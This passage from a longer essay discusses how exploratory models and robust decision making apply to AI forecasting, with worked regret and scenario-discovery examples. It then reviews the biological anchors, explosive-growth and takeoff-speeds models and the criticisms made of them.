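Hodges also suggests, slightly facetiously, a cheaper source of ideas. Researchers could draw up briefing charts with blanks for the numbers, pay his 15-year-old nephew to fill them in, and keep any chart they can plausibly explain. Logically, they would be in the same position as if the numbers had come from a combat model. The comparison is unfair to a model whose assumptions are supported by good evidence, but Hodges reports that validating a combat model usually meant checking whether its output looked reasonable and changing the model if it didn't.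 The resulting output mostly reflects what the modellers were already willing to believe.

### Finding the assumption that matters most

An exploratory model can also show which assumption has the largest effect on the answer, and therefore what to investigate next. *Contributing to health system resilience during pandemics via purchasing and supply strategies* used many runs of a supply model to look for the uncertainties, such as export restrictions or production capacity, that most affected shortages of protective equipment and ventilators.

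The time-horizon example is small enough to work through by hand, starting from the earlier result of about 60 months (a present horizon of 1 hour, a threshold of 1,000 hours and a doubling time of 6 months) and changing one number at a time. The ranges below come from the estimates and measurement errors given in earlier sections.

| What changes | Range | Months to the milestone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
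| Doubling time | 2.5 to 7 months | 25 to 70 | 45 |
| Threshold | 250 to 20,000 hours | 48 to 86 | 38 |
| Present horizon | 2.3 times longer or shorter | 53 to 67 | 14 |

On these figures, uncertainty about the doubling time matters most, and small errors in the present horizon hardly matter. But this ranking depends on the ranges, which come from outside the model. If new measurements narrowed the doubling time to between 3.5 and 5 months, it would account for a difference of only 15 months. The threshold would then matter more, because it would account for about 25 months at a doubling time of 4 months.

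Changing one number at a time works here because the equation is simple. Bankes warns that in a more complicated model, a small change in an input can make the output jump, and the jump may lie in the middle of that input's range. An analyst who tries only the highest and lowest values could miss it. A few extra runs are therefore weak evidence that an assumption doesn't matter.

### Is an outcome possible because a model produces it?

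An existence proof relies on the idea that what happens in a plausible model could happen in the world. Yet modellers often include assumptions they know are false. Climate models, for example, use simplified formulas for clouds. It isn't obvious why a result that follows from false assumptions should count as a real possibility.

If a model's assumptions could all be true given what we know, then so could any result that follows from them, because a fact that ruled out the result would also rule out the assumptions. This argument fails if we know that one of the assumptions is false. Suppose a milestone arrives within 2 years in a model because AI companies triple their electricity supply every six months. If no country could build power stations that fast, the model hasn't shown that 2 years is possible, though the milestone might still arrive by then for some other reason.

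Roussos (2022) points out in *Possibilities in climate science* that the word "possible" also has several meanings. Tripling the electricity supply every six months may break no law of physics, at least for a while, but still be incompatible with what we know about construction. Forecasters usually need the sense that accounts for current knowledge, which philosophers call epistemic possibility. Roussos also distinguishes whether a claim is possible from whether evidence supports it.

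In *Epistemic possibilities in climate science*, the philosopher Joel Katzav counts a claim as epistemically possible if nobody knows it to be false and it fits what we know, at least roughly, about how the world basically works. Under this definition, a model's result can be possible even if its formula for clouds is somewhat inaccurate. Someone still has to judge whether the formula is accurate enough for that result, because one that works for global temperature might be useless for rainfall in one valley.

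The philosopher Gregor Betz describes a dilemma about the burden of proof. Under "modal inductivism", a scenario counts as possible only once someone has shown that it is compatible with what we know. Under "modal falsificationism", it counts as possible until someone shows that it isn't. The inductivist rule could lead people to ignore a serious danger because nobody has finished analysing it, while the falsificationist rule admits almost anything imaginable that nobody has refuted. The choice matters most for worst cases, the subject of *What's the worst case?* (2010). Betz responds by distinguishing several kinds of possibility, each with its own methods. He suggests that in some fields simulations may be most useful for inventing scenarios, with other methods used to show that those scenarios are possible.

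AI forecasters who call a date "not ruled out" are usually following the falsificationist rule. The rule is reasonable for deciding what to study further, but it means the phrase may reflect how little anyone has checked.

### Possibilities or probabilities?

Some philosophers go further and argue that we should use climate models only to establish what is possible, because we don't know enough to turn their results into reliable probabilities. In *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*, Corey Dethier argues that this view lacks a good motivation, conflicts with successful scientific practice, and cannot correct for known biases.

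Suppose nine of ten climate models warm too quickly in simulations of the past century, all because of the same error. A scientist who works with probabilities can give the nine less weight or adjust their results. Someone who only lists ten possible futures has no obvious way to use this information, unless the error is bad enough to rule the nine out completely. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change relaxed the assumption that all state-of-the-art models are equally good in its sixth assessment.

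In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, Katzav (2025) replies that the case against probabilities survives both Dethier's criticism and recent improvements in how scientists calculate them. Katzav concedes that a poor account of what "possible" means can undermine the alternative. *A possibilistic epistemology of climate modeling* proposes asking whether a model's output is possible and, if so, how remote that possibility is.

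Asking how remote a possibility is brings the two sides closer together, because ranking possibilities by remoteness can use much of the same evidence as estimating a rough probability. Dethier also argues only that scientists should interpret models probabilistically in at least some cases. Climate scientists can draw on well-tested physics and a long temperature record to do this. AI forecasters have a few years of measurements and no comparable theory, so the case for using models only to identify possibilities is stronger for their models than for climate models.

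### How-possibly explanations

Philosophers call an account of how something could come about a "how-possibly explanation", as distinct from an account of how it actually came about. Some regard it as an ordinary explanation that still lacks evidence. Others think it answers a different question, why the thing isn't impossible, and is complete once it has removed the supposed obstacle.

Another of Forrester's models shows why a false assumption doesn't always spoil such an explanation. A company was losing market share during economic downturns while similar companies were not, and Forrester looked for a cause inside the company. As Richardson recounts, he built a model in which the market had no limit and no rival could take away sales. This assumption is unrealistic, but it makes the explanation more convincing because it removes the most obvious outside causes. If a company's own decisions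 can hold it back even in that market, they could do so in a real one. To find out whether they did, someone would have to examine the company's records.

A model in which AI reaches a milestone by 2028 can work in the same way. If all its false assumptions make progress harder than it really is, the model is a good answer to someone who thinks 2028 is impossible. If some make progress easier, for instance by leaving out the time experiments take, that person can reasonably reply that the obstacle is still there.

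## How can one make decisions with models that only show what is possible?

People can sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on what will happen. Researchers at RAND built a method called robust decision making around this idea. They designed it for deep uncertainty, when people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. Lempert (2025) explains in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the method is meant to produce better decisions rather than better predictions.

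Robust decision making starts with a plan, and analysts use an exploratory model to look for futures in which the plan fails. Analysts more often start with a best estimate of the future and recommend the best response to it. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) call this "predict-then-act" and accept that it works well when the predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. When they aren't, people may argue about the projections instead of the solutions, or choose a plan that fails if the future turns out differently.

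### How the method works

Decision makers first list their choices, the uncertainties they cannot control, the relationships that connect choices with results, and their measures of success. A computer model usually represents the relationships. In *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems*, Bankes describes a carmaker that had to choose between six new product programmes, with about a billion dollars at stake. The uncertainties included production costs, consumer taste, exchange rates and oil prices, and one measure of success was return on investment.

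Programme 2 looked best under the company's standard assumptions. But those assumptions amounted to a forecast of the car market 7 to 12 years ahead, and one could easily think of plausible futures in which another programme did better. Bankes doubted that asking the staff for probabilities would help, since they would probably choose numbers that led to the answer they already wanted.

The analysts instead run every choice through many futures, each with a different combination of assumptions. They often compare the results by regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the future that occurs:

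regret = result of the best choice in that future − result of this choice in that future

In a bad enough future all six programmes might lose money, and the one that lost least would still have zero regret. Bankes's team mapped each programme's regret across a range of production costs and sales volumes. No programme was best everywhere, but staff from different departments could point to the part of a map that worried them and discuss it.

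The next step, scenario discovery, is to find the conditions under which a choice fails. Because there are too many runs to inspect one by one, often thousands, analysts use a statistical algorithm to look for a short description that separates the failures from the successes, such as "costs are high and demand is low". They judge a description by its coverage (the share of all failures that fit it) and its density (the share of runs fitting it that are failures).

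The time-horizon equation from earlier sections is simple enough to show this by hand. Suppose a government's safety programme takes five years to complete, and the plan fails if an AI milestone arrives within that time. The milestone may be 8, 10, 12 or 14 doublings away, and each doubling may take 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 months. That makes 24 runs, and the plan fails in 10 of them.

| Description | Runs that fit | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
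|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of 4 months or less | 8 | 8 | 80% | 100% |
| Doubling time of 6 months or less | 12 | 10 | 100% | 83% |
| Doubling time of 6 months or less, and at most 10 doublings to go | 6 | 6 | 60% | 100% |

A government that worries more about missing a failure than about false alarms would use the 6-month description, which includes every failure and only two successes.

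It can then revise the plan to measure the doubling time during the first year and, if the result is 6 months or less, switch to an emergency programme that finishes three years after the start. The revised plan fails in only 5 of the 24 runs. RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), an early book on the method, recommended adaptive strategies of this kind.

The revised plan needs testing too. Bankes suggests that whenever a plan succeeds in every future tried so far, people and search programs should look for harder futures. If no plan succeeds in all of them, they should look for new plans, perhaps by combining two that fail in different circumstances. Bankes acknowledges that no amount of searching makes a plan safe against every surprise.

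### A water plan in southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier, wrote a long-range plan in 2005 that relied on 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water and did not account for climate change. Lempert and colleagues report that in 2007 RAND researchers tested the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, the agency's ability to meet its own goals, the price of imported water and the spread of water-saving technology. They counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases.

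The researchers varied six uncertain quantities, but high costs came from a combination of three conditions. Rain and snowfall had to drop by at least 10 percent, the water soaking into the region's aquifers had to drop by at least 3 percent, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected. If any of these conditions was missing, the plan generally did reasonably well.

They then tried a version in which the agency would compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. With the same early investments as before, this version failed in only about 30 cases. The agency chose to add more recycling and more storage of surplus water, which reduced the failures to 25. Adding every improvement on the list would have prevented nearly all the failures but would have been harder to carry out. According to Lempert and colleagues, even some customers who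 doubted climate change supported the chosen plan.

The fall from 120 failures to 25 happened in a model, so it is evidence about the real water supply only if the model describes that supply well enough. The 120 failures also don't mean that the original plan had a 60 percent chance of failing, because the researchers didn't choose cases in proportion to their probability. They were using the method because nobody knew those probabilities.

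### Preparing early or waiting

Suppose a government can prepare early for fast AI progress or wait. The costs, in arbitrary units, are:

| Choice | Cost if AI advances fast | Cost if it does not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare early | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Wait | 20 | 0 | 16 |

If AI advances fast, preparing is the better choice, and waiting has a regret of 20 − 4 = 16. If it doesn't, waiting is better, and preparing has a regret of 3. The statistician Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which requires no probabilities. Here that means preparing early, because its largest regret is 3 and waiting's is 16.

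Expected cost does need them. If p is the probability of fast progress, preparing has an expected cost of 4p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + p, and waiting has an expected cost of 20p. Preparing is cheaper on average only if

3 + p < 20p, so p > 3/19, or about 16 percent

At a probability of 5 percent, preparing costs 3.05 on average and waiting costs 1. At 30 percent, preparing costs 3.3 and waiting costs 6.

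A consistency check can show that fast progress is not ruled out, but not whether its probability is above the 16 percent threshold. Someone who puts it at 5 percent can accept the result and still prefer to wait, because passing an easy check barely raises the probability. The check matters more to someone who had thought fast progress nearly impossible, since it can lift their estimate past the threshold, as it would have in the earlier example.

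The threshold can still make a lot of argument unnecessary. Forecasters who put the probability of fast progress at 25 percent and 60 percent disagree a great deal, but both should prepare because both estimates are above the threshold. When the threshold falls between two estimates, as it might for Lifland and someone who rejects superexponential growth, the decision depends on their dispute about how hard long tasks are.

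The threshold also depends on the costs. If waiting cost 100 in the fast future instead of 20, the threshold would fall to 3 percent. If unnecessary preparation cost 12 instead of 3, it would rise to 43 percent. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, discuss the common argument that preparing too little costs more than preparing too much. They warn that the costs of preparing too much are easy to underestimate because they are spread out and slow to appear. For instance, rules might favour large companies over start-ups, or discourage research without anyone noticing the loss. A government could therefore estimate the cost of unnecessary preparation at 3 when it should be 12.

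### What the answer depends on

The results of robust decision making depend on which futures the analysts include. If they had left out the runs with doubling times of 10 and 12 months, the five-year programme would have failed in 10 of 16 runs instead of 10 of 24, though nothing about AI would have changed. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. Of the 15 scenarios that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency used to decide what capabilities the country needed, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Omitting a future can do as much damage. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as happened with COVID-19.

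One remedy is to choose in advance the dimensions on which the futures differ and include every combination. Mengesha and colleagues used three yes-or-no distinctions, such as whether a harm was intended, which gave eight scenarios for each kind of threat. This makes bias easier to see but does not remove it. When several scenarios fitted a combination, the team chose the more severe ones, and they acknowledge that most of their scenarios fit rapid AI progress better than slow progress.

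Extreme futures can also dominate the result. The max-min rule means choosing the option with the best worst case. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate-economy models, describes this rule as often too conservative. Suppose preparing cost 19 if AI advanced fast and 18 if it did not, while waiting still cost 20 if AI advanced fast and 0 if it did not. Max-min would favour preparing, which saves 1 if AI advances fast and wastes 18 if it does not, whereas minimax regret would favour waiting.

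But a single extreme future can also decide a choice based on regret. Suppose the original costs still apply, but there is a third future in which preparing early commits the country to the wrong technology and costs 30, while waiting costs nothing. The largest regret from preparing is now 30, so minimax regret favours waiting, even if the third future has a one in ten thousand chance of happening. An analyst could leave that future out as too unlikely, but that would be a judgement about probability.

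Analysts can give less weight to the worst case by choosing the option whose regret stays within an acceptable limit in the most futures. With a limit of 5, preparing is acceptable in the fast and slow futures, and waiting is acceptable in the slow and wrong-technology futures, so each passes in two out of three. If the analyst splits the fast future into two versions, one driven by better chips and the other by better algorithms, preparing passes in three out of four and waiting in only two. The rule now selects preparing, because counting fast progress twice has the same effect as giving it a higher probability.

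Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether the advice to seek robust, good-enough options seems reasonable only because it relies on unstated probabilities like these. They also ask what justifies settling for good enough when one could look for the best option and count robustness among its merits. They discuss possible justifications from decision theory and voting theory, and use them to choose between versions of the advice.

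Supporters of the method can reply that one can bring in probabilities openly at the end. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking what one would have to believe to prefer option B to option A, and the 16 percent threshold is an answer to such a question. Their example is a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, which Congress considered renewing in 2007. RAND researchers ran a model thousands of times with different values for 17 uncertain quantities. The two that mattered most to whether the guarantee would save taxpayers money were the probability of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses a future Congress would pay for.

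The guarantee saved money over a wide range of both. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had found that it would cost money, because they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. Almost any other assumption would have reversed their answer. Here people could disagree about the probabilities and still agree about the guarantee. But when the threshold lies in the middle of the plausible range, they still have to judge which side of it the true value is on. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* concludes that none of the methods for deep uncertainty gives policymakers a unique robust solution.

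### Acting on a flawed model

*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* is by titotal, the pseudonymous physicist who drew the six curves. It ends by recommending plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" about AI and warning against actions that could go badly wrong if the forecast behind them is mistaken. Most of all, titotal objected to people making major life decisions based on "shoddy toy models".

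Someone who works in AI governance replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepting the technical criticism but disputing the advice. They argued that people have to act on some estimate, and that changing nothing is also a bet, usually that the future will resemble the present. In their view, saving less for a few years or delaying having children might be a reasonable hedge against fast progress, because most people could recover if it didn't happen. They also doubted that robust plans always exist. For example, someone who expects artificial general intelligence within a few years might look for a job in state policy now, but someone who expects it in 30 years might do better to spend a long time building expertise.

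There is a limit to titotal's advice. Suppose a career aimed at fast progress has a loss of 2 if AI advances fast and 12 if it does not, while a career aimed at slow progress has losses of 20 and 2. A compromise between them has losses of 15 and 10. The compromise never has the lowest expected loss, whatever the probability of fast progress. The fast-progress career is better if that probability is above about 36 percent, and the slow-progress career is better if it is below, so even a rough estimate is useful.

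That doesn't mean the estimate should come from the AI 2027 model. Another commenter on the forum pointed out that a bad formal model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. Others suggested using a wide range of models, including some in which progress stops, and giving the AI 2027 model little weight. One commenter largely agreed with titotal but thought the advice was hard to follow without at least a vague idea of how likely the different futures are.

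A person can take the probabilities from several models, and from people who distrust all of them, and check whether the decision changes anywhere in that range. If the decision stays the same, the flaws in any one model hardly matter. Otherwise, the person needs a better estimate or a choice that is easy to reverse.

### Applications to AI policy

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI, though few have run a model across large numbers of futures. *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) does so for automation policy, testing 81 packages of incentives and disincentives in thousands of scenarios. Its model distinguishes horizontal automation, in which machines take over human work, from vertical automation, which improves processes that are already automatic. All the best packages strongly encouraged vertical automation, whatever the policy's objective. Whether to encourage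 horizontal automation as well depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads without help.

Sytsma measures robustness partly by the probability of reaching a goal across the scenarios. That probability depends on how many scenarios of each kind the analysis includes, as in the example with two versions of fast progress. This is a weaker objection to the finding about vertical automation, which held for every objective. However, all the scenarios came from one economic model.

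Mengesha and colleagues used ratings instead of a simulation. They listed 65 capabilities a government might need in an AI crisis, such as containing a deployed system, and wrote scenarios for four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each scenario, they judged whether each capability would help, whether it would be ready in time and whether anything could replace it. They ranked the capabilities under several decision rules. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules, which suggests that a government could start on these before deciding how much risk to accept.

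The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a deployed system qualified in 32 percent, the highest figure. The team's own members gave the ratings, and they rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They say the ranking is tentative, and the study is better evidence that the procedure can work than that the ranking is right.

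Much of the other work relies on discussion. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July 2026 workshop where 46 leaders from AI companies, unions and other organisations considered two very different futures and looked for actions worth taking in 2026 in either. Girven reports 52 two-hour crisis exercises, each based on one of nine scenarios, in which participants practised responding to events such as cyberattacks and rogue AI agents. Participants can notice political and practical obstacles that a program would miss. But the workshop covered two scenarios and the exercises nine, far fewer than the 200 cases in the water study, so an action that works in all of them may still fail in a future nobody discussed.

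Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are useful on any timeline from policies that make sense only on some. They put technical expertise in government, the capacity to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination in the first group. The second includes strict safety requirements in the near future, which make sense if powerful AI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which makes sense if it isn't. They accept that even the generally useful investments might not be ready in time if AI advances as fast as some company leaders expect. In scenario discovery terms, such rapid progress is a condition under which the plan fails.

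They also recommend deciding in advance what would prompt a government to reconsider, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. With the best models able to complete tasks of about a work week by November 2026, that point may be near. But they warn against treating such signs as automatic triggers, because AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable without dramatic change in policy. The water agency's plan worked so well in the model partly because the model assumed the agency would act when the gap between supply and demand grew too large. An AI plan that depends on a government reacting in time should also be tested in futures where the government reacts late.

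## What did earlier models of AI progress establish?

Between 2020 and 2025, researchers built four well-known models to estimate when AI could do most human work, how quickly it would get there or what it would do to the economy. Each combined measurements with guesses, and the predicted dates depended heavily on the guesses. The results that have held up best describe what would follow if certain assumptions were true.

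### Biological anchors

In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked Cotra, one of its researchers, when human-level AI would arrive. According to *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, the foundation called the resulting report "informal".

Cotra compared the computation needed to train such an AI with the amount developers would be able to afford each year. She measured computation in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs.

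Nobody knew how much computation a human-level AI would need, so Cotra made several guesses based on biology, the "anchors" of the report's name. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and assumed different lengths for the tasks the AI would have to learn to plan, from seconds to years. Another counted all the computation that animal brains have performed over evolutionary history, most of it in nematode worms. Cotra averaged the guesses, weighting each by its plausibility. To estimate what developers could afford, she extended past trends in spending, the price of computation, and the discovery of methods that reach the same result with less computation. The resulting median date for human-level AI was about 2050.

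A simplified calculation shows how much the forecast date depends on the growth rate. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used a median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods, in line with Cotra's anchors. That is 13 tenfold steps above GPT-3. Progress towards it depends on effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander puts the growth Cotra assumed at 3.6-fold a year, which would complete the 13 steps in 23 years, in 2043. (Cotra's own date was later, partly because she expected spending on the largest training run to grow by only 3 percent a year after it reached about $200 billion.) Figures from the research organisation Epoch AI put the actual growth at 10.7-fold a year, which would complete the steps in less than 13 years, in about 2033.

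Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error in the growth rate, measured on a logarithmic scale. Cotra assumed that methods would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200 percent. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68 percent a year. She assumed slower progress because researchers can improve more easily on a narrow benchmark than on general ability. Most of the error came from the study's estimate, though. Alexander explains that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones like this benchmark. Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on the others.

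Nobody can score the 2050 date yet, because AI that can do all human work has not arrived. But the measurements show that the growth rate used to derive that date was wrong. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had objected that the whole model amounted to one assumption, that Moore's law (roughly, the steady fall in the price of computation) would continue. If computation gets cheaper indefinitely, developers will eventually be able to afford an absurdly large training run. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date if this one holds. That seems fair. But nostalgebraist also complained that a complicated model could depend on one or two poorly supported numbers, and the point about algorithmic progress, mentioned almost in passing, turned out to be the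 better objection.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He later summed up his reply to Cotra by saying, roughly, that neither of them knew the date, that her premises were clearly false, and that if he had to guess which way her dates were wrong, they were too late. He seems to have been right that they were too late, but people still disagree about why. Alexander thinks no new approach since 2020 has been big enough to count. A critic on the forum LessWrong thinks one has, because from 2024 AI systems became much more capable by using more computation on each answer, which Cotra's model did not measure.

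The same critic objects to averaging the anchors. Averaging reduces error when each estimate is a noisy measurement of the same quantity, but some of Cotra's anchors may have had nothing to do with how AI learns. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing them barely changes the date, but this doesn't show that the anchors in the middle were sound.

Cotra presented her model's result as what to expect, so the model was an estimate. But one of Alexander's readers suggested that if the right figure for algorithmic progress had produced a startlingly early date, social pressure might have led Cotra to adjust other inputs until the date sounded reasonable again. The reader did not know whether this had happened and did not suspect deliberate deceit, but thought it relevant that Cotra later changed her estimate. If Cotra did adjust the inputs this way, the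 model was closer to a consistency check on a date people already found believable.

### Explosive growth

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, asked in a 2021 report whether world economic growth, recently about 3 percent a year, could exceed 30 percent a year at some point before 2100. At 30 percent, output doubles every 2.6 years.

The argument comes from economic growth theory. Suppose output depends on machines, workers and technology. If the numbers of machines and workers both double, output doubles, and if the larger economy also does more research, better technology raises output further. Each doubling then comes sooner than the last. For most of history, more output led to more workers, because more food kept more people alive. According to figures in Davidson's later *Takeoff speeds report*, world output would double in about 540 years at its growth rate from 1100 to 1500,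 and in 83 years at its growth rate from 1820 to 1870.

Then people in richer countries began to have fewer children, so extra output stopped producing extra workers. Doubling the machines alone raises output by only about 26 percent, if machines have the weight economists usually give them. Since 1870, output has taken between 15 and 33 years to double. If AI could do people's jobs, however, companies could build workers as they build machines, and growth could accelerate again.

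Davidson used a family of growth models and estimates of past output, which are very rough for ancient times. How much to trust each model was a matter of judgement. Davidson considered objections, such as the possibility that a few tasks AI cannot do would hold back overall growth, and concluded that explosive growth was plausible but far from certain.

The report's argument works better as a proof that faster growth is possible than as an estimate. The same theory explains both the last 150 years of steady growth and the acceleration before them, so the steady growth doesn't rule out anything faster. But a theory in which growth stays steady also fits the last 150 years. The argument also assumes that AI replaces human workers almost completely, and growth theory can't predict whether that will happen. Growth near 3 percent since the report barely tests a claim that runs to 2100.

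### The takeoff-speeds model

Davidson's 2023 model estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, a period he calls takeoff. Cognitive tasks are the parts of a job that people do with their brains or could do remotely, and each task is weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. AI counts as able to automate a task only if organisations could make the necessary changes to how they work within a year and would find it profitable to do so. Davidson starts at 20 percent because a single success, such as self-driving cars, might account for 5 percent, while at 50 percent AI might already have transformed the economy.

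The training requirement is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's best guess was 10³⁶ FLOP using 2020 methods. He guessed that AI able to do 20 percent of the tasks would need 10,000 times less, or 10³² FLOP. AI developers have to cross this gap during takeoff, and Davidson thought any factor from 10 to 100,000,000 was plausible.

The evidence about the size of the gap was weak and gave conflicting estimates. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's. After trying both models, Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. Brain sizes suggested a factor of only about 100. In data on humans, a 10 percent larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points. About 24 such increases make a brain ten times as large and add 120 points, which seemed enough to cross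 the gap. An AI model ten times as large might need 100 times as much computation to train. Davidson admitted to "extrapolating heroically" here.

At each small time step, the simulation multiplies software efficiency, computation per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute of the largest training run, then uses this to calculate the share of tasks that AI can automate. Automation speeds up research and economic growth, which increase the effective compute available at the next step. Once AI can automate 6 percent of tasks, investors recognize its potential and increase spending much faster.

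If AI takes over a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and output rises by a factor between

1 ÷ (1 − x) and 1 ÷ (1 − x)³

In Davidson's model, automating half of the tasks multiplies output by 2 to 8. The lower figure assumes that AI only matches people's output on each task. The upper figure is the lower one cubed and assumes unlimited AI labour. The exponent of 3 comes from Davidson's guess about how much the remaining human tasks would limit output. The same reasoning applies to research, so partial automation speeds up progress towards full automation.

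| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gap divided by average speed, with no help from AI | 8 |
| More detailed treatment of investment, with no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model with best-guess inputs | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 3 |

Part of the fall from 5 years to 3 came from a consistency check inside the model. Some combinations of inputs implied that AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy in 2023. Davidson rejected these combinations and drew new ones, which reduced the typical gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. This was a good use of a check because it removed inputs that seemed to conflict with the present and changed the forecast.

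The median date for full automation was 2043, with a 10 percent chance of a date before 2030 and about a 10 percent chance of 2100 or later. Takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. Davidson then widened this range by eye to between 0.3 and 20 years, to allow for sudden jumps in ability and delays in deploying AI, which the model did not represent. He called these probabilities "massively in flux".

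Davidson also labelled several inputs as guesses. The estimate of how far a shortage of physical equipment would limit growth was a "wild guess", and the investment assumptions were "hacky". The longer *Takeoff speeds report* adds that most of its metrics for AI's abilities, including the share of tasks AI can perform, are not straightforward to measure. Still, Davidson gave reasons for the inputs and offered the result as a forecast, so the model was an estimate. Readers could also change the inputs on a website, which made the model a tool for trying assumptions. A simplified takeoff model later formed part of AI 2027.

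In 2025 a researcher, John Crox, updated the model, and Alexander reports that it gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's measurements, but the measurements were only part of the reason. Faster growth in effective compute moved full automation from 2040, the date in the interactive version, to late 2034. Crox then judged that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research and development. Given the model's assumptions about how automation rises with compute, this lowered the training requirement from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP and brought the central date to late 2028. The average over an aggressive, a central and a cautious scenario was about 2030. Crox acknowledged that the 2.5 percent was hard to support with data. The last few years of the change therefore rest on a new judgement, which forecasters can try to replace with a measurement.

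### When harder tasks bring automation forward

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum found that raising the computation required for the hardest tasks in the model can lower the requirement for the easiest ones. Suppose we learn that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more computation than we thought, and learn nothing new about the easier ones. To represent this, a user raises the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and the gap from 10⁴ to 10⁷, which leaves the requirement for 20 percent automation at 10³² FLOP. In the model, AI then automates 6 percent of tasks about 2.5 years sooner, so investors also react sooner.

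This happens because users enter only the training requirement and the gap, and the program calculates the requirements for other levels of automation from those two numbers. It takes the seventh root of the gap, called the unit, and divides the training requirement by the unit raised to a fixed power: 4 for 50 percent automation, 7 for 20 percent, 8.5 for 10 percent and 9.5 for 5 percent.

| Share of tasks automated | FLOP needed, original inputs | FLOP needed, harder final tasks |
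|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 10³⁹ |
| 50% | 5.2 × 10³³ | 10³⁵ |
| 20% | 10³² | 10³² |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 3.2 × 10³⁰ |
| 5% | 3.7 × 10³⁰ | 3.2 × 10²⁹ |

The unit is the seventh root of the gap, so the requirement for 5 percent always equals the requirement for 20 percent divided by the unit to the power of 2.5. The wider gap raises the unit from 3.7 to 10. This lowers the requirement for 5 percent almost twelvefold and the requirement for 6 percent, which the program finds by interpolation, about tenfold. Crox puts the growth of effective compute in the original interactive model at about 2.5-fold a year (lower than Alexander's figure of 3.6). At that rate, a requirement ten times lower is met two and a half years sooner.

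The critic rewrote this part of the code so that the requirements below 20 percent were fixed fractions of the 20 percent requirement. Changing the estimated difficulty of the hardest tasks then no longer affected the early milestones, and takeoff with the harder final tasks lasted 11 years instead of about 8.6. Davidson, who commented on a draft of the critique, had a reason for linking the two ends, which was that if tasks above the 20 percent mark are close together in difficulty, tasks below it probably are too. The critic accepted that this might be true and did not claim that the new version was better.

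Whether Davidson's link makes sense depends on what someone has learned. Evidence that tasks in general differ more in difficulty than we thought could reasonably change the estimates for both the first and the last tasks. Evidence that the last tasks need a different and more demanding kind of training shouldn't lower the estimate for the first ones. Users of the website cannot express this second view by changing the training requirement and the gap, and they might not notice that the program has replaced it with a different view.

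### Bridging premises

The critic's main argument does not depend on objections to the code. Davidson drew the general lesson from the model that, for a given training requirement, a slower takeoff means full automation comes sooner. This happens in the model because a wider gap means that AI can do 20 percent of tasks earlier, and this AI then helps researchers automate the rest.

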